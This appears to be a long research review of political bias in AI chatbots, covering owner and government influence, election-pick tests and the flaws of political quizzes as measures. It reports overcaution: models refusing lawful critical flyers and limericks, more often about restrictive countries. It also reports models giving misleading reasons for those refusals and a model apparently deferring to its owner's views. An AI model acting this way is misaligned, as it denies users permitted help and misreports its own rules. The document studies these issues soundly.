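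The Decoder reported that Grok 4, released the same month, sometimes searched for Musk's opinion first when users asked about a controversial subject, even though its system prompt called for sources from all sides. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced xAI's explanation in a blog post (Willison (2025)). According to xAI, when the model is asked what it thinks, it reasons that an AI has no opinions but that xAI made it, and so it searches for the company's or Musk's view. xAI responded by changing the prompts. If xAI's account is right, a model can follow its owner's politics without anyone having rewarded conservative answers.

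A test before the 2026 midterm elections also suggests that search matters. Convovo, a design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), Grok picked the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT picked the Democrat in 97%. GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts. OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

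Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. Without web access, it declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases (Begeek, *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk*, 2026). Much of the lean seems to depend on what Grok reads before it answers. Training may still contribute, because it could teach a model which sources to look for. The refusals may also come from instructions. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a study of bias auditing, reprints a Grok 4 system prompt that let the model ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer.

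Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six chatbots. In each, the user revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk, asked a question and pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, Grok 3 moved towards the views of both liberal and conservative users, whereas Grok 4.3 moved towards conservatives' views but gave liberals centrist answers. Grok 4.3's accommodation also extended to gun control, on which users had revealed no view. Timoneda notes that outsiders usually cannot tell which stage of development produced such behaviour.

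xAI's Grok also writes an online encyclopedia, Grokipedia, so its output reaches people who never open the chatbot. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compares the encyclopedia with Wikipedia. Wikipedia's account of Governor Mike DeWine of Ohio signing an abortion ban in 2019 is neutral, while Grokipedia's opens with "A longstanding pro-life advocate". A classifier of political text gave a near-certain probability that the Grokipedia sentence came from a supporter of conservatives. The sentence could reflect favouritism towards Republicans, exaggeration of whatever views a politician holds, or Musk's own politics.

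Liberals are therefore right that an owner can tilt a chatbot within days. The evidence that xAI has done so through preference fine-tuning is much weaker. If Grok kept its rightward lean with no system prompt and no web search, that would suggest the lean came from training, but the business version and the 27 refusals are evidence against that. Those results come from different versions of Grok, and xAI may have changed its training between them.

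Democrats also fear that the federal neutrality order could have a similar effect on other companies, because vendors that want government contracts have a reason to please the administration. Comparing the same models' answers before and after their makers adapted to the order would show whether this has happened.

### Refusals and who decides what may be said

Civil libertarians care less about which way a chatbot leans than about what it refuses to do. They argue that adults are entitled to read and write lawful political speech, and that a few companies should not restrict that right for everyone who uses their models. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, bases a similar argument on international human rights law in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). It adds that a refusal built into one model can spread to every product that uses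 the model.

Critics usually suspect that chatbots refuse requests because of rules about harm and the raters, judging models and filters that apply them. A rater who sees a risky request can reward a refusal without losing anything, while the user who wanted help has no say. Critics on the left share part of this complaint. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that refuses the request "tell me a story about a trans person", and argue that such a refusal can reinforce the prejudice it was meant to avoid.

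Timoneda's experiment suggests that restraint is a policy rather than an inability to answer. Every chatbot agreed with the user about whether pineapple belongs on pizza. On abortion, GPT agreed with users of every political view, and Gemma, an open model from Google, took no position with anyone. Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never answered anyone else, though it did not adopt the conservative users' views. An average political-lean score could miss this difference because it would leave out most of the users Claude declined to answer.

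A chatbot's refusal to give its own view on abortion is easier to defend than a refusal to draft a lawful protest leaflet. The user can still form a view on abortion without the chatbot's. Timoneda also cites experiments in which conversations with AI changed people's preferences between candidates, which gives companies a reason to be careful. Refusing to draft the leaflet is more restrictive because the opinion is the user's own.

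Civil libertarians are also wary of government remedies. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a policy statement about companies that secretly train models to distort factual answers for ideological reasons. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, called the FTC's premise speculative. By contrast, he considered the refusals that the Oversight Board had documented a real problem.

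Civil libertarians therefore face an awkward choice, because a company that trains its model to avoid politics is making an editorial decision, and a law against that decision would let the state make it instead. Disclosure avoids some of this difficulty. The Board wants companies to publish government requests that affect their models and to tell users when a law or company policy has led to a refusal. The complaint would be much weaker if chatbots rarely refused lawful requests, treated all sides alike when they did, and users had good alternatives. Users already have some alternatives, since Grok 4 Fast wrote every critical flyer and limerick that the Board requested.

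### One set of values for many countries

Critics of Western influence start from the fact that a few companies sell the same assistants around the world. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues argue that these assistants favour the values and ways of speaking of the groups that build them, which implies that other people's deserve less attention. People who rely on a chatbot for advice and writing may gradually adopt its assumptions without anyone forcing them to, because they seldom see alternatives. Chalkidis likewise finds that developers neglect cultural and geopolitical bias, and warns that alignment could have a "flattening effect" on cultural differences. These researchers work at European universities, so they write about people outside the West but don't represent them.

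In this argument the raters are the problem, but hiring them in more countries may not solve it. Raters need suitable equipment and skills, so they may not be typical of their countries, and they may still give the ratings they guess a Western employer wants. AI feedback has a related weakness, since it may be good at reducing hate speech in Western settings but poor at recognising it elsewhere. Values also change, and old ratings preserve what some people thought at the time. A developer who wants to update the ratings must decide which changes in opinion to follow.

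Chatbots sometimes answer the same political questions differently in different languages, which is some evidence against the simple charge that training gives them one set of values for the whole world. Timoneda cites a study by Urman and Makhortykh in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19% in English. Timoneda also cites work finding that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered questions about abortion differently in Polish and Swedish. These gaps could come from the text available in each language or from separate company rules, and neither explanation requires raters with American values.

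A better test would be to train copies of one base model on ratings from different countries, question each copy in the local language, and compare its answers with local opinion. If the copies answered alike, the raters' nationality would be an unlikely cause of any mismatch, and researchers could examine the pretraining text or the written principles instead.

The charge also depends on the reader's reference point. If an assistant treats same-sex marriage as a settled question, a religious reader in Lagos could see it as Western and a religious reader in Dallas could see it as left-wing. Both would be objecting to the same answer, so evidence for one complaint would often be evidence for the other.

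### Models that defer to governments

Following local norms is harder to defend when a government punishes people for breaking them. China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold the country's core socialist values. Critics of state influence worry that such restrictions can also affect users abroad, and that even American models may have absorbed them. The Oversight Board tested this in March 2026 on ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

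The researchers chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). In each place they picked four targets: a public office, a named leader, an institution and the government as a whole. They then made seven requests about every target:

- a flyer criticising the target, for a protest in that place
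- a limerick satirising the target
- yes-or-no opinions on whether the target had done a good job, whether there were good reasons to protest against it and whether the user should support it
- an argument that violence against the target was justified, and a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence

The researchers sent each request five times, 14,000 in all, and received 13,524 usable responses. They wrote in English from an Australian internet address, through developer interfaces with the optional safety filters turned off. In a system prompt, they told the models to follow the user's instructions exactly. They then used an automated classifier to separate answers from refusals. On a separate sample, its labels matched those of human reviewers 97% of the time.

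The models refused 34% of the requests for critical flyers and limericks about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. After adjusting for differences between models, places and targets, the odds of a refusal were about 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places. The size of the effect is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 27), as expected with only ten places. The models declined to give an opinion 41% of the time for each group, and refused more than 90% of the violent requests about each.

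Only some models showed the gap. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% of requests for critical material about permissive places and 59% about restrictive ones. Llama 4 Maverick refused 0% and 30%, respectively. The Board's text and its table on Taiwan give conflicting rates for several Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT models, so the overall result is more reliable than any ranking of companies.

The models' explanations were often misleading. Claude Sonnet 4 refused four of five requests for a flyer against Turkey's president, and once said its rule covered "any political figure, regardless of country". But it wrote all five flyers against Trump and all five against King Charles.

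When they gave opinions, most of the models were more likely to recommend supporting the governments of the permissive places, so they were not expressing admiration for autocrats. They were more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against the restrictive governments, but 57% of those answers mentioned risk, compared with 12% for the permissive places. DeepSeek's models, by contrast, seem to defer to their home government. DeepSeek-V3 was favourable to Chinese authorities in all 60 of its opinions about them. DeepSeek-R1 was favourable in 84% of its opinions about China but only 2% of those about Turkey, another country with restrictive laws.

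The Board could not determine the cause, but it suggests that weak associations in training text explain some of the differences and that later alignment explains the more consistent behaviour. An Associated Press report, carried in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Chatbots at Risk of Spreading Government Restrictions on Speech* (2026), points to government-influenced text in other languages. Local law alone does not easily explain the result for Taiwan, which has strong protections for speech. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests for critical material about Taiwan's authorities, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places.

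The flyer request also has a weakness. The Board warns that models might be less willing to help people in Brisbane protest against China, but its prompt placed every protest in the country being protested against. Refusals could therefore reflect concern for the protester's safety. Repeating the request with the protest in Brisbane would help separate that explanation from deference to a foreign government. If the gap disappeared, the charge of state influence would be much weaker. The limerick refusals are harder to explain by safety concerns, since the limericks involved no protest, but they were also less frequent.

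### Which charges can be true together

These charges rarely contradict each other on the facts, because they concern different companies, topics or reference points. Convovo's test supports both conservatives who complain about OpenAI and liberals who complain about Grok, at least when a user forces the models to choose. The critics disagree more about remedies. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues want democratic institutions to help decide which values AI systems follow, while civil libertarians distrust any state that does so. A critic who wants models to respect local norms may also have to accept models that refuse to mock a king, though the Oversight Board considers such refusals a violation of a universal right.

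| Charge | Where the lean would enter | What would count against it | Can be true together with | Conflicts with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies train in progressive views (conservatives) | company policy, raters or web text | equal treatment of both sides in mirrored prompts | company interests, Western values, and a rightward tilt at another company | a rightward tilt, if both concern the same model and issues |
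| Companies train in their own interests (left) | written principles, instructions to raters, and raters' guesses about employers | equal help for and against unions or AI regulation | all the other charges | civil libertarians, over a public role in choosing values |
| Owners tilt models rightwards (liberals) | system prompt and search sources, possibly training | political answers that stay the same when the owner changes the instructions | company interests, and a progressive lean at another company | a progressive lean, if both concern the same model and issues |
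| Models refuse lawful political requests (civil libertarians) | rules about harm, filters and government pressure | few refusals, at equal rates for all sides | all the other charges | any remedy that lets a government define neutrality or harm |
| Models carry Western values (critics of Western influence) | raters, written principles and pretraining text | an equally close match to opinion in other countries | progressive views and company interests | critics of state influence, over whether to follow local limits on speech |
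| Models defer to governments (critics of state influence) | content rules, pretraining text and company caution | equal refusal rates once the danger to the user is the same | company interests and refusals of lawful requests | critics of Western influence, over whether to follow local limits on speech |

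## What political quizzes measure when a model takes them

Much of the evidence that chatbots lean left comes from political questionnaires written for people. Rozado (2024) gave 24 models a series of these questionnaires (*The Political Preferences of LLMs*). The best known is the Political Compass Test, an online quiz that researchers have used on language models since at least 2022. Its faults therefore affect much of this research, and other quizzes share many of them.

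### From answers to coordinates

The Political Compass Test asks the taker to answer "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree" to 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". The website gives points for each answer and combines them into an economic score, from left to right, and a social score, from libertarian to authoritarian, each between -10 and +10. In *On Using Self-Report Studies to Analyze Language Models*, Pikuliak (2024) counts 19 propositions that affect the economic score and 43 that affect the social one. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test's makers have not published the scoring formula. Researchers usually submit a model's answers to the website and accept the scores it returns.

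Two popular alternatives work in much the same way. 8Values has 70 statements and four axes, and SapplyValues has 46 statements and three axes. Both offer a neutral answer option.

Researchers give a model one of these quizzes by putting each proposition into a prompt, usually followed by the possible answers and an instruction to choose one. Some let the model write freely instead, and have a second model label the text as agreement or disagreement. With some models, researchers can also check which option the model gives the highest probability, instead of using a written answer.

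### No neutral option

The Political Compass Test allows four answers to each proposition, none of which expresses mixed feelings. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found 12 studies that had given the test to language models. Ten used prompts meant to make the model choose one of the four answers. Only three checked whether the results held when the prompts or the order of the questions changed. All 12 tested GPT-3.5 and only five tested any other model, so the studies agreed partly because they measured the same model.

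The researchers then gave all 62 propositions to ten models, listing the four answers but not telling the models to choose one. A version of Mistral 7B gave valid answers most often, but only 76% of the time. Three of the four GPT models gave no valid answers, and the fourth gave one. The researchers read 100 of the invalid replies. In 95 of them, the model said it could not express an opinion. Of the same 100, 63 gave arguments on both sides, 22 argued for one side, and only 6 refused outright. The test cannot score the 22 one-sided replies, though some of them may well have been slanted.

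Next, they tried four prompts that put increasing pressure on the model. The mildest told it to answer only with the label. The strongest added that if it didn't, the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-4 gave few or no valid answers with any of them, while GPT-3.5 gave valid answers at least 80% of the time. The Llama 2 models complied with plain instructions but stopped when the prompt mentioned the lost job. So the prompt's wording helps determine which models get a score at all.

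Röttger and colleagues argue that researchers should not draw conclusions about a model from the side it picks under pressure if it would not normally pick one. Tam similarly attributes the left lean in fixed-choice studies to the format. The argument is convincing for users who ask an open question and get a balanced reply. But forced-choice results are relevant to users who insist on a straight answer, as Convovo did when it asked chatbots whom to vote for.

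### Agreement bias

People tend to agree with survey statements regardless of content. Survey researchers call this acquiescence bias, and one estimate puts the effect at around 10%. If a model did the same, it could get a political score without having any political tendency.

Suppose a quiz has 20 statements. On 12 of them agreeing counts as a left-wing answer, and on the other 8 it counts as a right-wing answer. The score is the number of left-wing answers minus the number of right-wing answers, divided by 20. Someone who takes the left-wing side every time scores 1, and someone who takes the right-wing side every time scores -1. A model that says "agree" to everything gives 12 left-wing answers and 8 right-wing ones:

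$$\frac{12 - 8}{20} = 0.2$$

The quiz places this model 0.2 to the left, although it holds no view and would also have agreed with the opposite of every statement. A model that always disagrees would score 0.2 to the right. More generally, a model that ignores the content and agrees with probability $p$ has an expected score of $0.2(2p - 1)$, which is zero only when $p = 1/2$.

Real questionnaires can have the same imbalance. *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (Ceron, Falk and colleagues, 2024) collected 239 statements from seven European countries' voting-advice websites, which match voters to parties. The answers of a simulated model that agreed with every statement matched left-wing and centrist parties more often than right-wing ones.

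Röttger and colleagues found a related pattern on the Political Compass Test when they asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral to write texts, such as blog posts, that took a clear stance on each proposition. On 19 of the 62 propositions for GPT-3.5, and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in its writing. The reverse never happened. On economic propositions, 67% of GPT-3.5's changes and 70% of Mistral's were from left to right. Since every change was from agreement to disagreement, those changes must have been on propositions where agreeing counts as left-wing. Both models therefore looked further left on economics in the multiple-choice format than in their writing.

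On social propositions, the same switch mostly made the models look more libertarian. Free text may have the opposite bias, since 79% of 200 sampled answers disagreed with the proposition. The comparison shows that the score depends on the format, but not which format is more accurate.

Models do not always lean towards "yes", either. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) put questions about legal texts to five models, sometimes as a choice between two labels and sometimes as a yes-or-no question. In English, the models leaned towards "no". Four of the five did so even when asked whether they disagreed, so that "no" meant agreement. German and Polish showed no clear pattern. The questions were about matters such as whether a contract clause was valid, so the result may not carry over to politics. But it does mean that researchers have to measure agreement bias for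 each model and question format instead of subtracting a standard amount.

One method is to ask about each issue in both directions. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, took political statements from the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey, and added the Political Compass Test for comparison. For each of the 89 statements, GPT-4 wrote a reworded version and a version expressing the opposite political view. The researchers asked 11 models about all three versions with ten introductions, running each combination three times, for a total of 88,110 responses.

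They then calculated a lean separately for statements on each side. If a model agrees with $A_d$ statements on side $d$, disagrees with $D_d$ and is neutral on $N_d$, then

$$\text{Bias}_d = \frac{A_d - D_d}{A_d + D_d + N_d}, \qquad \text{Lean} = \frac{\text{Bias}_{\text{right}} - \text{Bias}_{\text{left}}}{2}$$

The lean ranges from -1 (furthest left) to 1 (furthest right). On the invented quiz, the model that always agrees would have a bias of 1 on both sides, so its lean would be 0. The unequal numbers of statements no longer matter, because the formula averages within each side before comparing the two. Neutral answers also pull the lean towards 0.

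With this measure, Faulborn and colleagues found no model clearly on the right. GPT-3.5 leaned substantially left, GPT-4 was close to the centre, and no model was extreme. The assistant versions of three open model families were further left than their base versions, though the estimates for the base models were very uncertain.

The Political Compass Test exaggerated the lean of some models, including GPT-3.5. The test and the World Values Survey questions ranked the models in similar but not identical orders, with rank correlations of 0.71 for economics and 0.6 for culture, where 1 would mean the same order. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed with a Political Compass proposition that people who can work but refuse to should not expect society's support, and with a World Values Survey statement that the government should do more to provide for everyone. The first answer counts as right-wing and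 the second as left-wing, and a model that agreed with every statement would give both answers.

### Refusals left out of the score

A quiz needs an answer to every question, so researchers often discard cases where a model does not give one. Kamal and colleagues planned 2,880 runs of the Political Compass Test but kept 2,693, because they had to discard the whole test when a model failed to answer a question. Faulborn and colleagues dropped about a third of their responses because their classifier could not identify the stance with enough confidence. If a model avoids some issues, its score describes only the ones it discusses.

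In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) measure avoidance separately from agreement. They asked models how far they agreed with 105 statements about American economic and social issues, without restricting how they answered. Another model then sorted each reply into one of four levels of agreement or a fifth category, "prefer not to answer". This fifth category differs from a neutral option on a quiz. Wachter and colleagues note that, in surveys of people, a middle answer such as "maybe" tends to be ambiguous and is not the same as declining to answer.

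The analysis uses item response theory, a statistical method that takes account of differences between questions. In the first stage, the probability that a model avoids statement $i$ is

$$P(\text{avoids } i) = \frac{e^{\alpha_i(\theta - \beta_i)}}{1 + e^{\alpha_i(\theta - \beta_i)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's general tendency to avoid political statements. The threshold $\beta_i$ is the value of $\theta$ at which a model avoids statement $i$ half the time, and $\alpha_i$ sets how sharply avoidance rises around that threshold. The curve has the same S-shape as in the Bradley-Terry model.

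The second stage covers only the replies that take a position. It applies a similar curve to each step between neighbouring answers, such as "agree" and "strongly agree", and estimates a separate left-right score. A model can therefore be highly evasive and still lean strongly left or right when it answers.

To calibrate the scores, Wachter and colleagues trained left-wing and right-wing versions of GPT-3.5 and of a small Llama model, and gave them matching system prompts. The original GPT-3.5 avoided a clear position in 93% of its replies and the original Llama in 55%, while the two partisan versions of GPT-3.5 did so in less than 2%. When the original models did take a position, their scores fell between those of the partisan versions. They conclude that ordinary models are less ideologically biased than earlier studies suggested.

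That conclusion is sound for stated opinions, but the evidence that the remaining answers are balanced is weaker. GPT-3.5 was given each of the 105 statements 105 times and avoided taking a position in 93% of its replies. That left about 800 usable replies out of 11,000, and these may be concentrated on a few unusual statements. The partisan models used for comparison are also so far apart that a moderately left-wing model would fall between them too. A reply that avoids taking a position can still be slanted, like the one-sided replies that Röttger and colleagues found.

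### Wording effects

Small changes in wording can also change a score. Röttger and colleagues wrote ten versions of the question that introduces each proposition. When they asked Mistral for its "perspective", it scored -3.6 on the economic axis and -5.2 on the social one. When they asked how it "perceives" the proposition, it scored -6.0 and -3.5. GPT-3.5 scored -1.5 and -1.9 when they asked how it perceived the proposition, and -3.2 and -4.4 when they asked it to "state" its opinion. These shifts were larger than the distance the quiz's website put between Joe Biden and Donald Trump before the 2020 election.

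GPT-3.5 and Mistral stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart throughout. But GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 propositions when the wording of the question changed, and Mistral did so on 14. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view".

Ceron and colleagues ran a more demanding test of consistency. They paraphrased the voting-advice statements, negated them and replaced key words with their opposites. They also swapped the order of the answers and collected 30 responses to every prompt. For comparison, six students answered a sample of 50 statements in their original, paraphrased, negated and opposite forms.

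They measured consistency with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two sets of answers are identical and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict. A consistent respondent should score close to 1 when a question is paraphrased and well below 0 when it is negated, because negating the question should flip the answer. On paraphrases, the largest model, Llama 2 70B, scored 0.89, about the same as the students' 0.90. On negations it scored only -0.36, compared with the students' -0.69, and two small models scored about -0.1. A model that agrees with both a policy and its negation has no position on that policy for a quiz to measure.

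Some newer models are more stable, at least when only the introduction changes. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave the Political Compass Test, 8Values and SapplyValues to 26 models, ten times each. They also tested seven models with the ten introductions that Röttger and colleagues had used. Differences between models explained about 95% or more of the variation in scores on both axes of the Political Compass Test, while differences between introductions explained about 1% or less. A model's economic score typically varied by only 0.1 to 0.4 points between introductions.

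This is good evidence that newer models give repeatable answers, but it does not rule out agreement bias. A model that agreed with every statement would also get the same score under all ten introductions. Sakhawat and colleagues left the statements unchanged, arguing that even a minor rewording of a standard questionnaire would require new evidence that it still works. That is reasonable when surveying people, but only reversed statements would show whether a model agrees with everything.

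### Unknown validity for machines

A quiz is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A few opinions can be informative about a person's politics because people's opinions tend to go together. Someone who wants lower taxes, for example, is also more likely to vote for certain parties. Pikuliak knows of no scientific research behind the Political Compass Test even for people, and argues that we can't assume models' opinions go together in the same way. The test's social axis includes propositions about astrology and abstract art, and combines nationalism, religion, social conservatism and militarism, which may go together among Americans but need not in a model.

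Sakhawat and colleagues found evidence of this problem when they compared the three quizzes. Economic scores on the Political Compass Test correlated closely with those on 8Values (0.92) and SapplyValues (0.91). But the Political Compass social score had almost no correlation with the SapplyValues score for authority (0.03) and a much stronger one with the score for cultural progressivism (0.72). The Political Compass Test placed 25 of the 26 models on the libertarian side, while SapplyValues placed 21 of them slightly on the side of authority. The "libertarian" label that many studies give chatbots may therefore mean little more than "socially progressive".

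Chance is also a problem when a quiz has few questions. On the invented 20-item quiz, a model that tossed a coin for every answer would typically score about 0.22 from zero, further than the always-agreeing model. Pikuliak simulated 1,000 random answerers on the Political Compass Test. Their scores scattered widely, and he could not rule out random answers for most of the models in one well-known study. Repeating the test solves this problem, and the models in the 2026 audit were far too consistent to have been guessing.

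Kamal and colleagues tested the quizzes' validity by training copies of four small open models on eight datasets. Four were political, including news articles and conversations about politics, and four were not, including film reviews and maths problems. Training on maths moved Llama 3's economic score on the Political Compass Test by 3.2 points, which should not happen if the test measures political views. Across the four models, non-political training produced significant shifts about as often as political training. The effects on 8Values were similar. Settings that control the randomness of the output had little effect on either quiz.

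They conclude that the political content of the training data makes no difference to the shifts. Their detailed results support only a weaker claim, that the shift can't be predicted from how political the data is. The content did matter, because political and nonpolitical data often moved the same model by very different amounts. Training on general conversations moved Llama 3's economic score by 2.2 points, while political conversations hardly moved it. For Gemma, political news moved the economic score by 1.5 points, while film reviews had almost no effect.

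A quiz score that changes after post-training could reflect new political tendencies or a change in how the model responds to questionnaires. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses quizzes to show that preference fine-tuning makes models left-wing. To tell the two explanations apart, a study would need a comparison group, such as a copy of the model trained on non-political preferences.

A valid score should ideally also predict what a model does in other tasks. Sakhawat and colleagues had their 26 models rate the political slant of 1,063 news articles and found no significant link between a model's quiz scores and its rating errors. With only 26 models, though, their test could easily have missed a moderate link.

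### Items tied to one country

Many quiz items make sense only in a particular place and time. One Political Compass proposition is that "our civil liberties" are being curbed excessively in the name of counter-terrorism. People in Paris and Beijing would be judging different governments, and their answers might have changed as the laws did. A model has no country, so its answer depends on an assumption about which country is meant. Another proposition is that no broadcaster should receive public funding. In Britain that would threaten the BBC, but in the United States much smaller sums are at stake.

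Researchers have dealt with this in different ways. Wachter and colleagues used only statements about American politics and limited their conclusions to English-language use in the United States. Ceron and colleagues compared models' answers with those of real parties in each country, which avoids relying on a quiz-maker's idea of what counts as left-wing. But they translated every statement into English, so a model may have judged a proposal from a Polish or Hungarian election by American standards.

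### Quizzes in the training data

The Political Compass Test is on the public web, where people also discuss their results, so its propositions probably appear many times in models' training data. Pikuliak warns that benchmarks in general can leak in this way. A model might repeat the answers people tend to post online, or recognise the quiz and respond differently than it would to a new question on the same subject. A developer could also train a model on the quiz until it scored zero, without changing the rest of its political behaviour.

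None of these studies measured how much leakage affects scores. Researchers could measure it by writing new propositions on the same subjects, keeping them private until the test, and comparing a model's answers with its answers to the published ones. Faulborn and colleagues partly guarded against leakage by using reworded statements, which a model is less likely to have memorised. Memorised answers alone therefore can't easily explain the lean they found in assistants.

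### Does agreement between quizzes settle the matter?

Defenders of the quizzes can grant all these faults and still point out that the results nearly always agree. In the 2026 audit, the Political Compass Test placed 25 of the 26 models in the left-libertarian quadrant, and the other quizzes gave similar results on economics. If each quiz is flawed in its own way, they are unlikely to all err to the left by coincidence.

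This reasoning works only if the errors are independent, and in the audit they were not. Sakhawat and colleagues used the same basic prompt for all three quizzes, telling the model to give exactly one coded answer and no explanation. They removed the neutral option for the Political Compass Test and discouraged models from using it on the other two. They did not reverse any statements. If this format pushes a model towards agreement, it could distort all three scores in the same direction, and a high correlation between them would not show that they are accurate.

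The better test is whether the lean survives in studies that correct some of the faults:

| Study | Neutral answers | Agreement bias | Missing answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sakhawat and colleagues | removed or discouraged | not controlled | ruled out by the instructions | 25 of 26 models left-libertarian |
| Ceron and colleagues | not offered | negated and opposite statements, and a separate analysis of "agree" and "disagree" | unclear responses dropped | larger models closest to left-wing parties |
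| Faulborn and colleagues | counted | reversed statements and a balanced formula | uncertain responses dropped | assistants mostly left, GPT-4 near the centre |
| Wachter and colleagues | counted as avoidance or weak agreement | only partly controlled | modelled separately | frequent avoidance, with the rest between two partisan models |

Ceron and colleagues' work helps the defenders most. They kept only the statements on which a model passed every consistency test, then looked separately at those it accepted and those it rejected. Right-wing parties reject more of the statements than left-wing parties do, so a model that habitually disagreed should look right-wing. But even Llama 2 70B's rejections matched left-wing parties about four times as often as right-wing ones, which neither a habit of agreeing nor a habit of disagreeing can explain.

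Two other results suggest quizzes do detect something. Rozado trained versions of GPT-3.5 on left-wing and right-wing material, and their scores on four tests moved in the expected directions. Grok 4.1 Fast scored +3.0 on the economic axis in the 2026 audit's test of different introductions, so the prompt does not push every model to the left.

The defenders are therefore probably right about which way many of the tested assistants lean, at least on economic questions and when a model takes a position. The size of a score is much less reliable, and a single score can hide large differences between issues. Ceron and colleagues looked at the statements that models answered consistently and found support for environmental protection, the welfare state and a liberal society. But the larger models also favoured law-and-order policies, which are more common on the right, and had no clear position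 on immigration.

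## Measuring slant in the answers users get

People are more likely to ask a chatbot whether the United States should keep the death penalty, or for help with an essay on immigration, than whether it agrees with 62 propositions. They usually get several paragraphs back. Studying these answers avoids the problems of forced-choice quizzes, but researchers have to decide which requests to send and who should judge the replies. Those decisions can change which company's chatbot looks most biased.

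### Asking readers of both parties

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford asked ordinary Americans to judge the slant of chatbots' answers. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that they put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. The subjects included transgender rights, school vouchers and birthright citizenship, and respondents suggested some of the questions. More than 10,000 people then compared anonymised answers in pairs and rated their slant. They made 180,126 evaluations, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

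On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats perceived one in the models of seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's, and xAI's came second. On average, people rated Google's and DeepSeek's models so close to neutral that the difference could be chance.

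The Democrats' ratings are the most persuasive part of the study. Democrats saw a slant in left-leaning answers, which they should have found neutral if people called answers slanted only because they disagreed with them. Raters also placed some answers near neutral or on the right. Hall's essay *AI's Political Architecture* gives three answers on the death penalty, and raters placed one from Alibaba's Qwen on the left, one from Gemini near neutral and one from Amazon's Nova on the right. The Qwen answer argued for abolition because an execution allows no second chance, and did not mention victims' families or deterrence.

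The researchers also told the models to take a neutral stance. The new answers used words such as "complex" and "careful" more often, and people rated them as less slanted and of higher quality. Perceived slant fell most among Republicans, who also became modestly more interested in using the models. A short instruction can therefore reduce the slant that readers notice, regardless of which part of training caused it. But readers may have been reacting partly to the cautious vocabulary, since an answer can call an issue complex and still give one side the better arguments.

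Hall and his coauthors repeated the survey with models released by late summer 2025. This time people rated Grok the most left-slanted, and Gemini was the only major model they did not rate as noticeably left-leaning. Republicans, Democrats and independents all rated answers without a slant higher in quality than answers slanted towards their own side. If the same people rated both slant and quality, some may have called an answer slanted because they thought it was bad.

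The survey measures the slant Americans perceive, and they can be wrong. The researchers limited this problem by choosing questions that depend mainly on values, but Hall acknowledges that an answer people find neutral may still be inaccurate.

### The Washington Post's 30 questions

In June 2026 The Washington Post published a test with a simpler scoring rule. It asked six models 30 questions each and sorted the answers by whether they contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that 80% of GPT-5.5's answers were left-only, as were 70% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's, 43% of Claude Opus 4.8's and 40% of Grok 4.3's. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers and only the left side in the rest. With only 30 questions per model, the gap between Claude and Grok is one answer.

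The sixth model was Arya, from the right-wing social media platform Gab, which says it built Arya on "conservative principles". Half of Arya's answers were left-only, and it gave left-only answers twelve times as often as right-only ones. The owner's politics are therefore an unlikely source of the left lean, as with Grok. Grok did give more right-only answers than any other model, including one on trans rights that matched Musk's public position. The Decoder takes that answer as a sign of deliberate intervention on the topic.

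The Post's instructions to the models affected these results. The Post limited answers to 30 words, asked for writing at the level of a 14-year-old and told the models not to give "the essay" a title. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a rerun that removed these instructions in stages. The last stage also dropped "fringe" questions, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. Questions were kept only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one.

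| Test conditions | GPT-5.5, left-only answers | Claude Opus 4.8, left-only answers |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43.3% |
| Rerun without the word limit | 62% | 16.7% |
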